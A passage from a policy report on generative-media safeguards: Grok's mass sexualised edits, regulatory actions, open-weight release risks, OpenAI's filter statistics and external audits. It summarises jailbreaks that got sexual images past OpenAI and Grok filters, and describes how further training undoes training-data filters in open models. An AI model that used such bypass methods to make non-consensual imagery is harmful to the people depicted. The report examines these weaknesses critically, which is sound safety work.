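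The figure for children is less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the count is so small, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The method does not support that wording, because 23,000 is a central estimate and the Center's category included swimwear. Even 19,000 images in 11 days would be appalling. On 15 January, 29% of the child images in the sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

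### Easy editing and instant posting

Grok's output rose 14-fold from one nine-day period to the next. Conger and colleagues attribute the surge to Musk's posts, not to a more realistic model. A safeguard that depended on realism would have been equally strict on 30 December and 1 January.

Grok's account made the abuse unusually easy. With an ordinary photo editor, the man would have to save his colleague's picture, upload it, download the result and send it to people. Each step is easy but gives a casual abuser a chance to lose interest. On X, the photo was already in front of him, and one short reply would edit it and publish the result where she and her followers could see it. AI Forensics stresses that plain requests worked, so users didn't have to trick the system.

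Conger and colleagues compare the Grok episode with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, which hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023. Grok's account produced more sexualised images than that in a day. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since a video takes more work than a picture and many of Grok's images were less explicit.

Realism mattered, because an edit that looks like a photograph of the woman's own body is probably more humiliating than a crude one. But xAI's models weren't unusually realistic. In the test by Shykula and colleagues, people spotted clips from Grok Imagine far more often than those from LTX 2.3, though the clips showed talking heads and are only indirect evidence about bikini edits.

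CIR's analysts observed that ChatGPT and Nano Banana, Google's image editor, had been "far less visibly abused at scale", and took this as a sign that even basic safeguards work. They may well be right, but Grok posted its pictures in public, where researchers could collect them by the thousand. ChatGPT and Nano Banana deliver theirs privately, so only OpenAI and Google can count what their tools produce.

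### The investigations in December 2026

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a case against X on 12 January and had not decided it by its October update. Ofcom has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including intimate image abuse, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It set aside the duties on protecting children from harmful content, without making findings, after X fixed a fault in its age checks for pornography. Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice, which would formally set out its case against X. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

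The European Commission ordered X in January to keep its documents on Grok until the end of 2026. The Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services, was still undecided when Vergnolle wrote about it on 3 December. She found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports and had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. AI Forensics points out that the Act did not cover Grok's separate website and apps, where the more explicit material remained available.

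Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, now xAI's parent company, on 23 November (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). Both states allege that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). New Mexico then sued Musk personally as well as his companies (MadRobot, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself*). No court has ruled on these allegations.

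The EU has banned AI systems that make non-consensual intimate imagery. The ban also covers systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent such imagery, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), so a company can't avoid it by calling its product a general photo editor. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*). Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule before it had enforced the existing ones.

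### ByteDance tightened after Hollywood complained

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, makes the video model Seedance 2.0, which generated clips with copyrighted characters and the likenesses of famous actors, including a fake fight between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt. In February 2026 the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big American studios, sent ByteDance a letter demanding that it stop.

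The MPA and ByteDance announced an agreement on 17 August. It covers the video and image generators in TikTok, the editing app CapCut and the AI tool Dreamina, but Knapp (2026), in *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok*, found that the two had shared few specifics. ByteDance had promised to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised use of copyrighted works and likenesses (TechNode, *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute*, 2026).

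The studios had a commercial interest in their characters and stars, and lawyers to defend it. A filter that recognises Tom Cruise does not protect a woman whose face is in no database, and China's consent prompt for face editing gives her little protection.

### ElevenLabs sells what OpenAI holds back

ElevenLabs sells voice cloning to the public. In 2025 it offered an instant clone, made from a minute or two of speech, and a professional clone, trained on at least half an hour. The speaker had to read a displayed text aloud for the professional version so that software could compare the voice with the recordings. Users making an instant clone only had to tick a box confirming they had the right to copy the voice.

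ElevenLabs therefore applied the stricter check to the more faithful copy, largely in line with the proposition. But the less faithful instant clone may be good enough for fraud. In the speaker-identity test by Barrington and colleagues, listeners usually took ElevenLabs clones for the real person. If an instant clone can pass as someone's daughter, she is protected only by a tick-box from the harm that the reading test was designed to prevent.

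Companies with similar products have applied different controls. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, examined six voice-cloning companies in March 2025 and found that ElevenLabs and three others relied on the user's assurance that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript, another of the six, required the speaker to record a statement of consent. In 2024, ElevenLabs also began blocking clones of some candidates' voices in American and British elections.

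### The companies side by side

The table combines launch rules with later changes. The Veo and ElevenLabs entries date from 2024 and 2025.

| | Google | xAI | ByteDance | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads of real people | Own avatar only, after a spoken check; rule for other photos not established | Accepted; X's public account blocks revealing edits | Safeguards on likenesses, few details | Tick-box for instant clones, reading test for professional ones |
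| Public figures | Not established | Appeared in 6% of AI Forensics' sample | Safeguards after complaints about actors | Some election candidates blocked |
| Sexual content | Explicit content banned | Adult content allowed in "spicy" mode | Not established | Not established |
| Voice | Speech editing withheld | Not established | Not established | Cloning sold to the public |
| Watermarks and labels | SynthID on all Omni videos | Not established | Hidden labels required in China | Public detector for its own audio |
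| Age limits | Veo: adults only in videos made from pictures | Tick-box on Grok's website in January 2026 | Not established | Not established |
| Published safety tests | Types of test, no results | Grok missing from X's risk reports | None announced with the August agreement | Not established |

The companies have the most reason to converge on marking. The EU's marking duty took effect on 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). No comparable rule sets a common standard for consent checks or requires companies to publish how often their filters fail.

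### What explains the differences?

Model capability explains Google's decision on speech editing and ElevenLabs' stricter check for professional clones, but not much else. The companies with the most convincing models do not consistently have the strictest rules, and xAI blocked edits that Google's policy already prohibited only after a scandal.

The law helps explain why a single company's rules vary, but it can't easily explain why companies selling to the same countries behave differently. Veo limits showing children in some regions, and X blocked the edits in countries where they were illegal. xAI's new restrictions also roughly matched the law's coverage. They applied only to X, which was subject to British and EU platform rules that largely didn't cover Grok's own website.

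Business models explain more of the companies' starting points. xAI treated adult content as a selling point, and X's head of product boasted of record engagement on 6 January, in the middle of the surge, without mentioning the images. Vergnolle cites reporting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. ElevenLabs could hardly withhold voice cloning, because its customers pay for it, whereas Google and OpenAI can withhold a voice feature and still have many other products to sell.

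Public pressure best explains when the rules changed. X restricted Grok's account twice within about a week as governments opened investigations, and ByteDance negotiated with the studios after receiving their letter. Both companies acted only after people had been depicted without their consent. Google, however, made its decision on speech editing in response to what the model could do, before the public could use it.

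## Can safeguards be scaled for downloadable models?

A developer's filters and account bans don't cover downloaded copies of a model, so the developer has to act before publishing the weights. It can choose the training data, change the model, write a licence and widen access in stages. After publication, the sites that host copies have more influence than the developer.

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, released the weights of its H3 video model in August 2026. H3 makes clips of up to 15 seconds with sound, and users can guide it with pictures, video and recordings. According to MiniMax, automated moderation of what users submit is part of a component that runs on the company's servers and isn't in the download. Including a filter in the download doesn't help much either. Stability AI included one with the first Stable Diffusion in 2022, and users could easily switch it off.

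Published weights can also give users more control than the original product did. Users can teach a model one person's face by training it further on photographs of that person, even if the model originally accepted only text. The cartoon generator was in the lowest device class because it took no uploads, so it would no longer belong there if its developer published the weights.

### A few models account for most of the material

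Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, examined which open-weight video models people use for sexual content. They counted search results for ten popular model families on six Reddit forums (three of them explicit), a large site for sharing modified models, and an archive of that site. They used explicit content as a proxy for non-consensual imagery because searching for the latter would have been legally and ethically hazardous.

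Two model families accounted for 86% of the results on the explicit forums, compared with 40% on the general ones. On the sharing site, one of those families made 94% of the explicit videos and 91% of the ordinary ones, so its dominance there mostly reflects its general popularity. The forum figures suggest that some models particularly attract people who make explicit content, but they are rough because some model names are also ordinary words. The proxy also can't separate abuse from explicit videos of consenting or imaginary people. Still, if a few models produce most of the material, the decisions of a few developers matter a great deal.

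Those developers published little about their safeguards. In their technical reports, four of the ten mentioned filtering the training data, one described safety changes to the model after training, and none mentioned a staged release. The researchers wrote to all ten and got one brief reply.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that developers foreseeably contribute to avoidable harm if they openly release a realistic video model without effective data filtering and later safeguards. They also argue that hosting sites are responsible for looking for and removing models built for abuse. Arkansas has written part of the developers' responsibility into law. Since April 2025, its attorney general has been able to sue the developer of an image generator used to make deepfakes if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards.

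Kamachee and colleagues argue that one developer's safeguards can help even when people can download a less careful rival's model. Small obstacles deter many people, they say, particularly as many of those who make this imagery are teenagers. They cite research which found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. The comparison is imperfect because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, whereas a man who wants a sexual image of his colleague has no legitimate substitute. But he might still give up, and the argument doesn't require him to find a substitute.

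### Filtering the training data

Stable Diffusion provides the best real-world evidence that filtering works. Stability AI trained version 1 on data that included substantial sexual material, then filtered adult images out of the training data for version 2, released three months later. On the sharing site, Kamachee and colleagues found at least 179,345 results for explicit images from version 1 and its variants, but only 128 for version 2, a ratio of about 1,400 to 1.

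That ratio exaggerates the filter's direct effect, because version 2 was less popular for ordinary uses too. The site listed 0.49 explicit modified models for every ordinary one based on version 1, and 0.20 for version 2, so by that measure explicit use was about two and a half times as common with version 1. But some users said they had abandoned version 2 because it couldn't make explicit images, so the filter may explain part of its unpopularity. A developer that filters its data may therefore lose users to one that doesn't.

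Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested a different filter, which removes pictures of children. Removing only known abuse images isn't enough, because a model can combine concepts it learned separately, such as children and adult sexual content. The researchers couldn't legally test for abuse material, so they used images of a child wearing glasses, with the glasses standing in for the sexual content.

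The best of more than 20 automated methods tested for finding children in training data found 93.9% of the pictures that contained a child, and wrongly flagged 35% of those that didn't. After a dataset of about 2.3 million pictures was filtered, an estimated 9,800 pictures of children remained. In the datasets of billions of pictures that companies use, millions would remain.

The researchers then trained image models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data and asked people to judge the results. With the filtered models, at most 12 prompts were needed for a 95% chance of getting at least one picture of a child wearing glasses. If the attempts were independent, more than one in five succeeded (1 − 0.78¹² ≈ 0.95). Filtering made the children look at least six years older on average. It also had side effects, such as making one model worse at drawing playgrounds.

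A hosted service has some chance of noticing a user who makes twelve attempts to get past a safeguard, and can then close the account. When someone runs a downloaded model on a private computer, nobody else sees the attempts, and each takes seconds.

Further training nearly undid the filter. One filtered model then needed only one more prompt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the other needed no more. Even a filter that missed nothing would have this weakness. To simulate such a filter, the researchers used a model that was older than a particular cartoon character. They couldn't prompt it to draw the character until they had trained it further.

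Creţu and colleagues conclude that current child filters give hosted models limited protection and open-weight models none. The exact number of prompts may differ for commercial models, which are much larger than the ones they tested, and for real abuse material, which is more complex than a child in glasses. The result for further training is more likely to generalize, because it held even when the model had never seen what the filter was meant to remove.

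The two papers seem to disagree about whether filtering protects open models because they measured different things. Kamachee and colleagues measured what a large population of users did, while Creţu and colleagues tested whether a determined person could succeed. Filtering may stop someone acting on impulse but fail against someone committed to making abuse material. Even that protection against impulsive use shrinks once a skilled user retrains the model and shares the result, because impulsive users can then download that version.

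Developers can also alter a finished model to suppress an ability. Kamachee and colleagues report that further training can partly reverse most such changes, though one experimental method withstood up to 2,500 training steps. They consider these methods worthwhile because the changes make misuse harder with little effect on ordinary pictures.

### What hosting sites can do

A hosting site can remove a retrained model from public view, but the original developer usually can't. In May 2025, under pressure from new regulations and payment processors, the sharing site banned models designed to reproduce real people. Users then worked together to save more than 5,000 of these models and upload them to Hugging Face, a general host for AI models. Hugging Face's rules already prohibited sexual content made without consent, but some of the models stayed up for nearly five months.

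One site's ban therefore moved much of the material elsewhere. It may still have deterred people who didn't know where the models had gone. If the main hosts had enforced similar rules at the same time, users would have had fewer places to move the models, although private copies would have survived.

### Release terms in 2026

Licences for open models vary widely. Lightricks' *LTX-2 Open Weights License 0.X* (2026) sets detailed rules for the company's LTX-2 video models. invideo's *Open Source Image Models* (2026) reports that the smaller version of the FLUX klein image model has an Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence that doesn't restrict what people make.

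| | MiniMax H3 (video) | LTX-2 (video) | FLUX klein 4B (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Special permission needed in the EU, UK, US and South Korea; commercial use only below $20 million in revenue | Paid licence needed from $10 million in annual revenue | Anyone |
| Content rules | Lawful use and other restrictions | No impersonation without consent; AI content must be disclosed | None in the licence |
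| Modified versions | Allowed | Allowed, under the same terms | Allowed |
| Enforcement after download | Legal action | Termination, a demand to delete copies, and a claimed right to restrict use remotely | Almost none |

None of the three licences becomes stricter as output becomes more realistic. Their clearest numerical limits concern revenue. The larger FLUX klein model has a stricter licence than the smaller one because it is non-commercial, but this restriction protects the developer's sales rather than the people users depict.

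LTX-2's ban on impersonation directly covers the harm, but Lightricks would rarely learn of a breach on someone's own computer, and it can't remotely restrict an offline copy. These limits matter because LTX 2.3 made the hardest clips to spot in the test by Shykula and colleagues. The company's next model, LTX-2.5, can edit real footage, according to gen-ai.news' *LTX-2.5* (2026). Google could withhold speech editing from Omni until it had studied the risks, because Omni runs on its servers, but Lightricks can't withdraw an editing feature from people who have already downloaded the model.

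MiniMax explains in its *Q&A About License* that it can enforce safeguards on its own service but has much less control once the weights leave its servers. It attributes the regional limits to unsettled regulation and, in the US, to a copyright dispute with Hollywood studios. People in the excluded places can apply for a licence if they commit to suitable guardrails. However, an apparent MiniMax staff member tells a user that applicants get access automatically, which would make the commitment little more than a formality. Another user points out that nothing stops people in those places from downloading the model anyway.

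### The case for open release

Open models allow research that hosted ones usually don't. Creţu and colleagues trained their models with Stable Diffusion's published design and used a released version to simulate perfect filtering. An outsider who can only send prompts to a company's server can't test how easily further training would remove a safeguard. Open models also let people edit private photographs without sending them to a company.

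Downloadable models also benefit competition. *英伟达团队下场！国产视频模型开源，硅谷公司上门谈授权* (江, 2026) describes how developers adapted H3 to run on consumer graphics cards and Apple computers. Pika, an American video company, built a faster version and published its weights in October, according to gen-ai.news' *Pika-Labs releases Pika-H3-Flex open weights on Hugging Face* (2026). Neither Pika nor the independent developers had to train a video model from scratch. Kamachee and colleagues accept that open models spread power more widely and help safety research, and don't call for a ban.

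Supporters of open release also argue that another open model adds little risk if people can already get an equivalent. But a hosted model with similar output isn't equivalent, because it comes with filters and account bans. According to The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model*, H3 ranked first for video editing among both open and closed models when MiniMax released it, so on that measure people had nothing as good to download before. The argument is stronger for a model that only matches its open predecessors, but small improvements can add up over a series of releases, as they can in a chain of medical devices each judged equivalent to the last.

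### Does irreversibility justify stricter safeguards?

X restricted Grok's public account about nine days after the surge in sexualised images began. That was far too slow, but X was at least able to do it. MiniMax's H3 had more than 24 million downloads in just over three weeks, and developers published over 300 modified versions. Repeat and automated downloads mean the number of users was probably much lower, but MiniMax could no longer recall the model.

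Suppose a hosted model and an open one share a flaw that causes the same amount of abuse each day in both. The hosting company fixes it after ten days, while copies of the open model stay in use for two years. The open model then causes about 73 times as much harm (730 ÷ 10). To keep the expected harm equal, its developer would have to make such a flaw 73 times less likely before release. Two years is a plausible assumption, since Kamachee and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion models trained on the original unfiltered data were still in common use in 2025.

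Irreversibility should therefore raise the standard of evidence required before release in proportion to the harm a model could do. It multiplies that harm, so it hardly matters for a generator that can only draw landscapes. Open release also has lasting benefits, which a long delay would postpone. But a company that waits can still publish the weights later, and publishing them can't be undone. Alibaba, for example, has offered its Wan video models only through its own servers since version 2.5, according to invideo, but people can still use the earlier open versions.

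Staged release makes use of this difference. Kamachee and colleagues suggest that a developer first offer the model on its own servers, then let customers train it further there, and publish the weights only after seeing how people misuse it. They acknowledge that this would burden small developers and academics more than large companies. Sand.ai could still do this with MAGI-2, a video model that it already sells access to and plans to release openly. In late November, Zhang (2026) reported in *Seedance 2.5 级别，价格只要 1/10，我们实测了计划开源的 MAGI-2* that MAGI-2 outranked ByteDance's closed Seedance 2.5 at turning pictures into video.

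Withholding part of a model is a weaker precaution. MiniMax left H3's high-resolution video module out of the release because of the module's complexity, not for safety. By early November, a team linked to Nvidia had built its own version on top of the open weights.

A test before release should cover what a model can do after someone has tried to remove its safeguards. None of the ten developers in the study by Kamachee and colleagues reported such a test. Creţu and colleagues propose that restoring a forbidden ability should take about as much effort as training a new model from scratch, but the filters they tested fell far short of this standard. A regulator that required it today would probably rule out the open release of any generator that draws realistic people, including many that researchers and small companies rely on. A less strict rule could require developers to show that their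 model, once retrained, would be no more useful for abuse than models people can already download.

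## Can outsiders check that safeguards match capability?

Outsiders can confirm that a company's safeguards keep pace with its models' capabilities only if they can measure both. They can test realism by generating pictures and showing them to people, but they depend on the company for most of the evidence about its safeguards. OpenAI's figures for its image models describe fairly well how the filters handle OpenAI's own test prompts, but they give little information about deepfakes of real people or how often users get forbidden images.

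### Why recall fell but the final rate didn't

For Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts designed to produce pictures that break its rules, and ran them in standard (or instant) mode and in thinking mode. Thinking mode produced so few violating pictures the first time that OpenAI ran the prompts again to collect enough for a reliable recall figure. An AI grader decided which pictures broke the rules, using the consensus of ten judgements.

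| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images made | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violating images caught | 658 | 406 |
| Violating images missed | 27 | 58 |
| Recall | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Unsafe-output rate | 0.87% | 0.84% |

In thinking mode, the model made violating images less than a third as often, but the filters missed about three times as large a share of them. As a result, violating images got past the filters at nearly the same overall rate in both modes.

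OpenAI trained thinking mode to turn harmful requests into safe pictures, which may also explain the lower recall. If the model avoids the most blatant violations, the remaining ones are subtler, and the same filters will miss more of them.

The unsafe-output rate alone doesn't show how much each mode depends on its filters. If someone bypassed all the filters, standard mode would deliver all 685 violating images instead of 27, about 25 times as many. Thinking mode would deliver 464 instead of 58, or eight times as many. Measuring this dependence requires recall, in addition to the unsafe-output rate, which measures what reaches users while the filters are working.

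OpenAI also measured its two layers of filtering separately. In standard mode, the image check would have caught 598 of the 685 violating images, and the prompt check 529. The prompt check would have caught 60 of the 87 images that the image check missed, leaving 27 that both missed. If the two layers made their mistakes independently, both would have missed about 20, so their weaknesses overlap a little.

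### Images 2.5 was not measurably safer

In September, OpenAI ran the same prompts through Images 2.0 and two versions of Images 2.5, Sunburst and Flare. The table shows the unsafe-output rate for each, and how often Sunburst produced a safe image. In the remaining cases, the safeguards blocked the request or the image.

| Category | Images 2.0 | Sunburst | Flare | Safe pictures from Sunburst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
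| Sexual | 2.07% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 10.4% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 87.7% |
| Violence and gore | 1.93% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 83.1% |
| Extremism | 2.56% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 84.6% |
| Self-harm | 1.51% | 1.13% | 1.13% | 76.6% |
| Political | 1.06% | 0.35% | 0.71% | 90.4% |
| Abuse | 2.54% | 1.69% | 2.54% | 72.9% |
| Wrongdoing | 2.45% | 2.86% | 3.27% | 86.9% |
| Other | 2.08% | 1.64% | 1.53% | 74.5% |
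| Overall | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% | 77.0% |

None of the differences in unsafe output is statistically significant, and some are based on very few images. The extremism percentages are consistent with a set of 39 prompts, which would make the fall from 2.56% to zero a difference of one image. The sexual content percentages are consistent with 193 prompts, which would mean four forbidden images from Images 2.0 and one from Sunburst.

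The overall rates fit a test of about 2,200 prompts, which would mean 36 forbidden images from Images 2.0 and 24 from Sunburst. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts on which the two models had different results. If Sunburst had failed only on prompts that Images 2.0 also failed, the fall from 36 to 24 would have been clearly significant. The fall was not significant, so Sunburst must have failed on at least ten prompts that Images 2.0 had handled safely, and the update seems to have added some failures while removing others.

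A larger test could settle whether Sunburst is safer. If the true rates were 1.64% and 1.09%, a tester using different prompts for each model would need about 7,000 prompts per model for an 80% chance of a significant result. Giving both models the same prompts, as OpenAI did, can reduce that number.

Unlike in the other categories, Sunburst rarely produced a safe picture in response to sexual prompts. OpenAI's checks blocked 89.1% of these prompts but needed to block only 11.9% of hate prompts. A new way past the checks would therefore probably do the most damage in the sexual category, which includes non-consensual intimate imagery.

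### The missing row for real people

OpenAI named more convincing deepfakes of real people, places and events as the new risk of Images 2.5. But it put "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in the "Other" category, together with religious figures, religious satire, attempts to trick the model and requests based on an image. An attempt to make a compromising picture from a colleague's photograph could belong there because it depicts a real person or because it is based on an image, and neither type of request has its own row. Some fakes of real people may also be in the sexual or political rows.

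The combined rate could hide very different results for compromising pictures of real people, the risk that OpenAI had singled out. The percentages for "Other" are consistent with 914 prompts, of which 15 led to forbidden images from Sunburst. If 50 of those prompts asked for such pictures, Sunburst's failure rate on them could be anywhere from 0% to 30%, depending on how many of the 15 failures were among them. OpenAI could easily add a separate row for these prompts, since it must already have a result for each one, and it published a separate figure for sexual videos of real people when it launched Sora 2.

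Even with that row, an outsider would need to know how much more convincing the pictures had become. Suppose viewers accepted 60% of the old model's forbidden fakes as genuine and 80% of the new model's. The new model's unsafe-output rate would then have to fall by a quarter, from 1.64% to 1.23%, for it to deceive no more people per attempt than the old one. At these hypothetical acceptance rates, Sunburst's 1.09% would be low enough, but Flare's 1.41% would not. OpenAI gives no such measure of realism, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures. The calculation also leaves out humiliation, because it covers only deception.

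### Why the rates can't be multiplied by billions of images

Sunburst's 1.09% rate can't be used to estimate how many forbidden images people make with OpenAI, because every prompt in the test was an attempt to get one, while most users want ordinary images such as birthday cards or product shots. Multiplying the rate by the 4 billion images that people make with OpenAI each week would give about 44 million forbidden images, which is a meaningless figure. OpenAI itself warns that the rates don't reflect how often such prompts arise in ordinary use.

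A real estimate depends on what share of requests are attempts of this kind. The earlier example used one in 100,000 for illustration. If the true share were a hundred times higher, the number of forbidden images would be a hundred times higher too. OpenAI doesn't give the share in its system cards for either model, and nobody outside the company can measure it directly.

Real attempts may also be easier or harder to stop than the test prompts. Some requests that look harmless produce forbidden images, and a count of obviously abusive prompts would leave those requests out.

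### What an outsider would need

The table lists five things that would let an outsider judge whether OpenAI's image safeguards have kept up with its models. Its second column covers the system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 and the announcements of weekly use.

| Needed | Available from OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The test prompts | Broad categories only |
| The grader's error rate | A warning that its labels may be wrong, without a rate |
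| A measure of realism | A statement that realism has increased |
| How common abuse is among real users | Total images per week, without the abusive share |
| Access to repeat the test | Public access to the products, but not to the grader |

Grading errors could change the results considerably. In the standard-mode test of Images 2.0, the grader judged 2,427 images harmless. If it was wrong about 1% of them, there were another 24 forbidden images. If the filters missed those too, the unsafe-output rate would be about 1.6% instead of 0.87%. Ten judgements reduce random errors, but not errors that occur because the grader consistently misapplies a rule. People could check for these by grading a few hundred of the images judged harmless.

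OpenAI has a good reason not to publish its test prompts, since abusers could copy the ones that worked. Companies could also adjust their filters to block the published prompts without getting better at blocking others. A trusted tester could use the prompts under a confidentiality agreement and add some new ones. Reusing the original prompts would allow comparisons over time, and the new ones would show whether any improvement extended to other prompts.

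Outside testers face legal as well as technical barriers to access. OpenAI's policies prohibit attempts to bypass its safeguards, according to a BBC report carried by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. An independent tester without permission may therefore have to break the rules to find out whether the safeguards work, and could lose the account needed for the test.

In November, OpenAI (2026) published fuller documentation for a different kind of filter, a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Its model card covers offline and online evaluation, performance across demographic groups, testing by partners and known limitations. A similar card for the filters that protect adults' likenesses could fill several of the gaps above.

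### Outside testing and how companies responded

Outside testers repeatedly obtained banned images from leading companies' generators in 2026. These results show that safeguards can fail, but usually not how often they do, because a tester can stop after a few attempts succeed.

Several of the findings came from Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. It has a commercial reason to publicise failures, though the BBC and other journalists saw some of its evidence. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) gives the timeline for a weakness that let users make sexualised images of real and fictitious people. The company found it on 1 January, reported it to OpenAI on 28 January and published its findings on 19 February. OpenAI later said it had fixed the problem of nude deepfakes, but Mindgard showed the BBC a new image made using a different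 method.

Mindgard reported a separate problem to OpenAI in May, involving sexualised and violent images, and received only an automated reply. Its researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the problem, but the block was easy to get around. According to the security company Malwarebytes, OpenAI had apparently not responded to the report by 22 June. After the BBC contacted it, OpenAI took further action and said it had added safeguards. Mindgard found that small changes could still produce worrying pictures.

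The sequence suggests that OpenAI responded faster to press attention than to Mindgard's private report. The company may have been working on a fix without telling Mindgard, so the lack of a personal reply doesn't prove that it ignored the warning. But a tester who hears nothing can't know whether to wait for a fix or warn the public.

Mindgard found a similar weakness in Grok, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*, published in July. SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, did not respond to Axios' request for comment. Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried to reproduce the result, but Mindgard said that repeated attempts could eventually succeed. Both accounts could be true. If one attempt in 20 worked, a reporter who tried ten times would have about a 60% chance of seeing only refusals. Journalists who test a product a few times can therefore confirm a failure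 but can't rule one out.

In October, security researchers fairly consistently got recent OpenAI and Google models to produce nude images, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the unsafe-output rate of about 0.5% in OpenAI's tests of sexual prompts, unless the researchers used an approach that those prompts didn't cover. OpenAI had acknowledged that its results applied only to a fixed set of prompts and the safeguards it had tested.

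Outsiders can also compare companies by giving every model the same prompts. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) tested several AI models this way, including two image generators. On T2ISafety, a set of safety tests, Google's Nano Banana Pro gave safe results 52% of the time, compared with 40% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. Nano Banana Pro tended to alter requests to make safer pictures. Seedream relied more on blocking, and when its filters failed, it tended to produce much more harmful images. Their difference resembles the one between OpenAI's thinking and standard modes.

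Nano Banana Pro's unsafe share of 48% can't be compared with the rate of about 1% for Images 2.5, because the figures come from different tests. Ranking the models would require a test that included both companies' models.

### What a provenance checker can verify

Outsiders can test provenance more completely than any other safeguard. They can make 1,000 pictures with ChatGPT, then crop, compress and screenshot them and see how many OpenAI's public checker still recognises. They can also submit genuine photographs to see how often the checker wrongly flags them. When OpenAI released Images 2.0, it described only internal tools for detecting the new watermark. Anyone can now check an image, and since 31 July OpenAI has also let developers and organisations run checks from their own software.

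A positive result is good evidence that an OpenAI product made or edited the file. It doesn't show whether the person depicted consented or whether a filter should have blocked the image. The hotel bar image and a holiday photo that its owner had brightened could both carry a valid signal.

But checking many files could provide some of the missing evidence about real abuse. Suppose a social network receives reports of 10,000 non-consensual intimate images and finds OpenAI's signals in 300. If the checker wrongly flags one image in 1,000, about ten of the 300 would be errors, leaving roughly 290 from OpenAI's products. This would be a minimum, because some people strip the signals or run the image through another program. Repeating the count after each release could show whether more forbidden images were getting past the safeguards, provided people hadn't become better at removing the signals.

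Such a study would have to protect the people in the images. Sending thousands of intimate pictures to OpenAI for checking would expose victims to another company. OpenAI could avoid this by letting the social network run the detector on its own computers and share only the totals.

### Will the new audits cover media models?

An auditor could examine prompts, grading and account records that a company won't publish. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027.

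In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) describes a voluntary accord signed in September. It has four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The risks Mascellino describes include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that access computer systems in unintended ways, but not deepfakes, sexual images or voice cloning.

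The accord could still cover media models. It applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that its term "super intelligence" refers broadly to AI. The risks named in the accord are examples, so a company could also ask its auditor to examine its image filters. But the accord gives the company no clear reason to do so, and the December commitments focus on whether models access digital systems in unexpected ways. Audits therefore seem unlikely to cover deepfake safeguards unless a company chooses to include them.

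The accord also doesn't settle how good the audits must be. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter professional standards, but the objection is sound. An auditor who had helped design a filter would have a reason to report that it worked. Desai also warns that customers might mistake a favourable but narrow report for approval of the whole system.

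AI labs are due to hire auditors by 31 December, but results may not follow soon. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so an auditor who found a serious weakness would have no power under it to stop a release, whereas the FDA can block a medical device. The accord also leaves out ByteDance, ElevenLabs, MiniMax and Lightricks, whose products include some of the video and voice generators that raise the hardest questions about likeness.

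An audit of OpenAI limited to the named risks could still cover part of an image model. In Images 2.5, the safety reasoning model that blocks dangerous biological diagrams also checks for other violations, including compromising images of real people. An auditor could test how well it detects a diagram for making a toxin without testing whether it blocks a fake nude of a colleague.

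## What should stricter safeguards depend on?

Before an auditor can check whether a company meets a standard, someone has to decide what should make the standard stricter. The five main candidates are how real the output looks, how much control users have over a real person's likeness, what the product is for, what harm it has already done, and how far its output reaches.

### Realism

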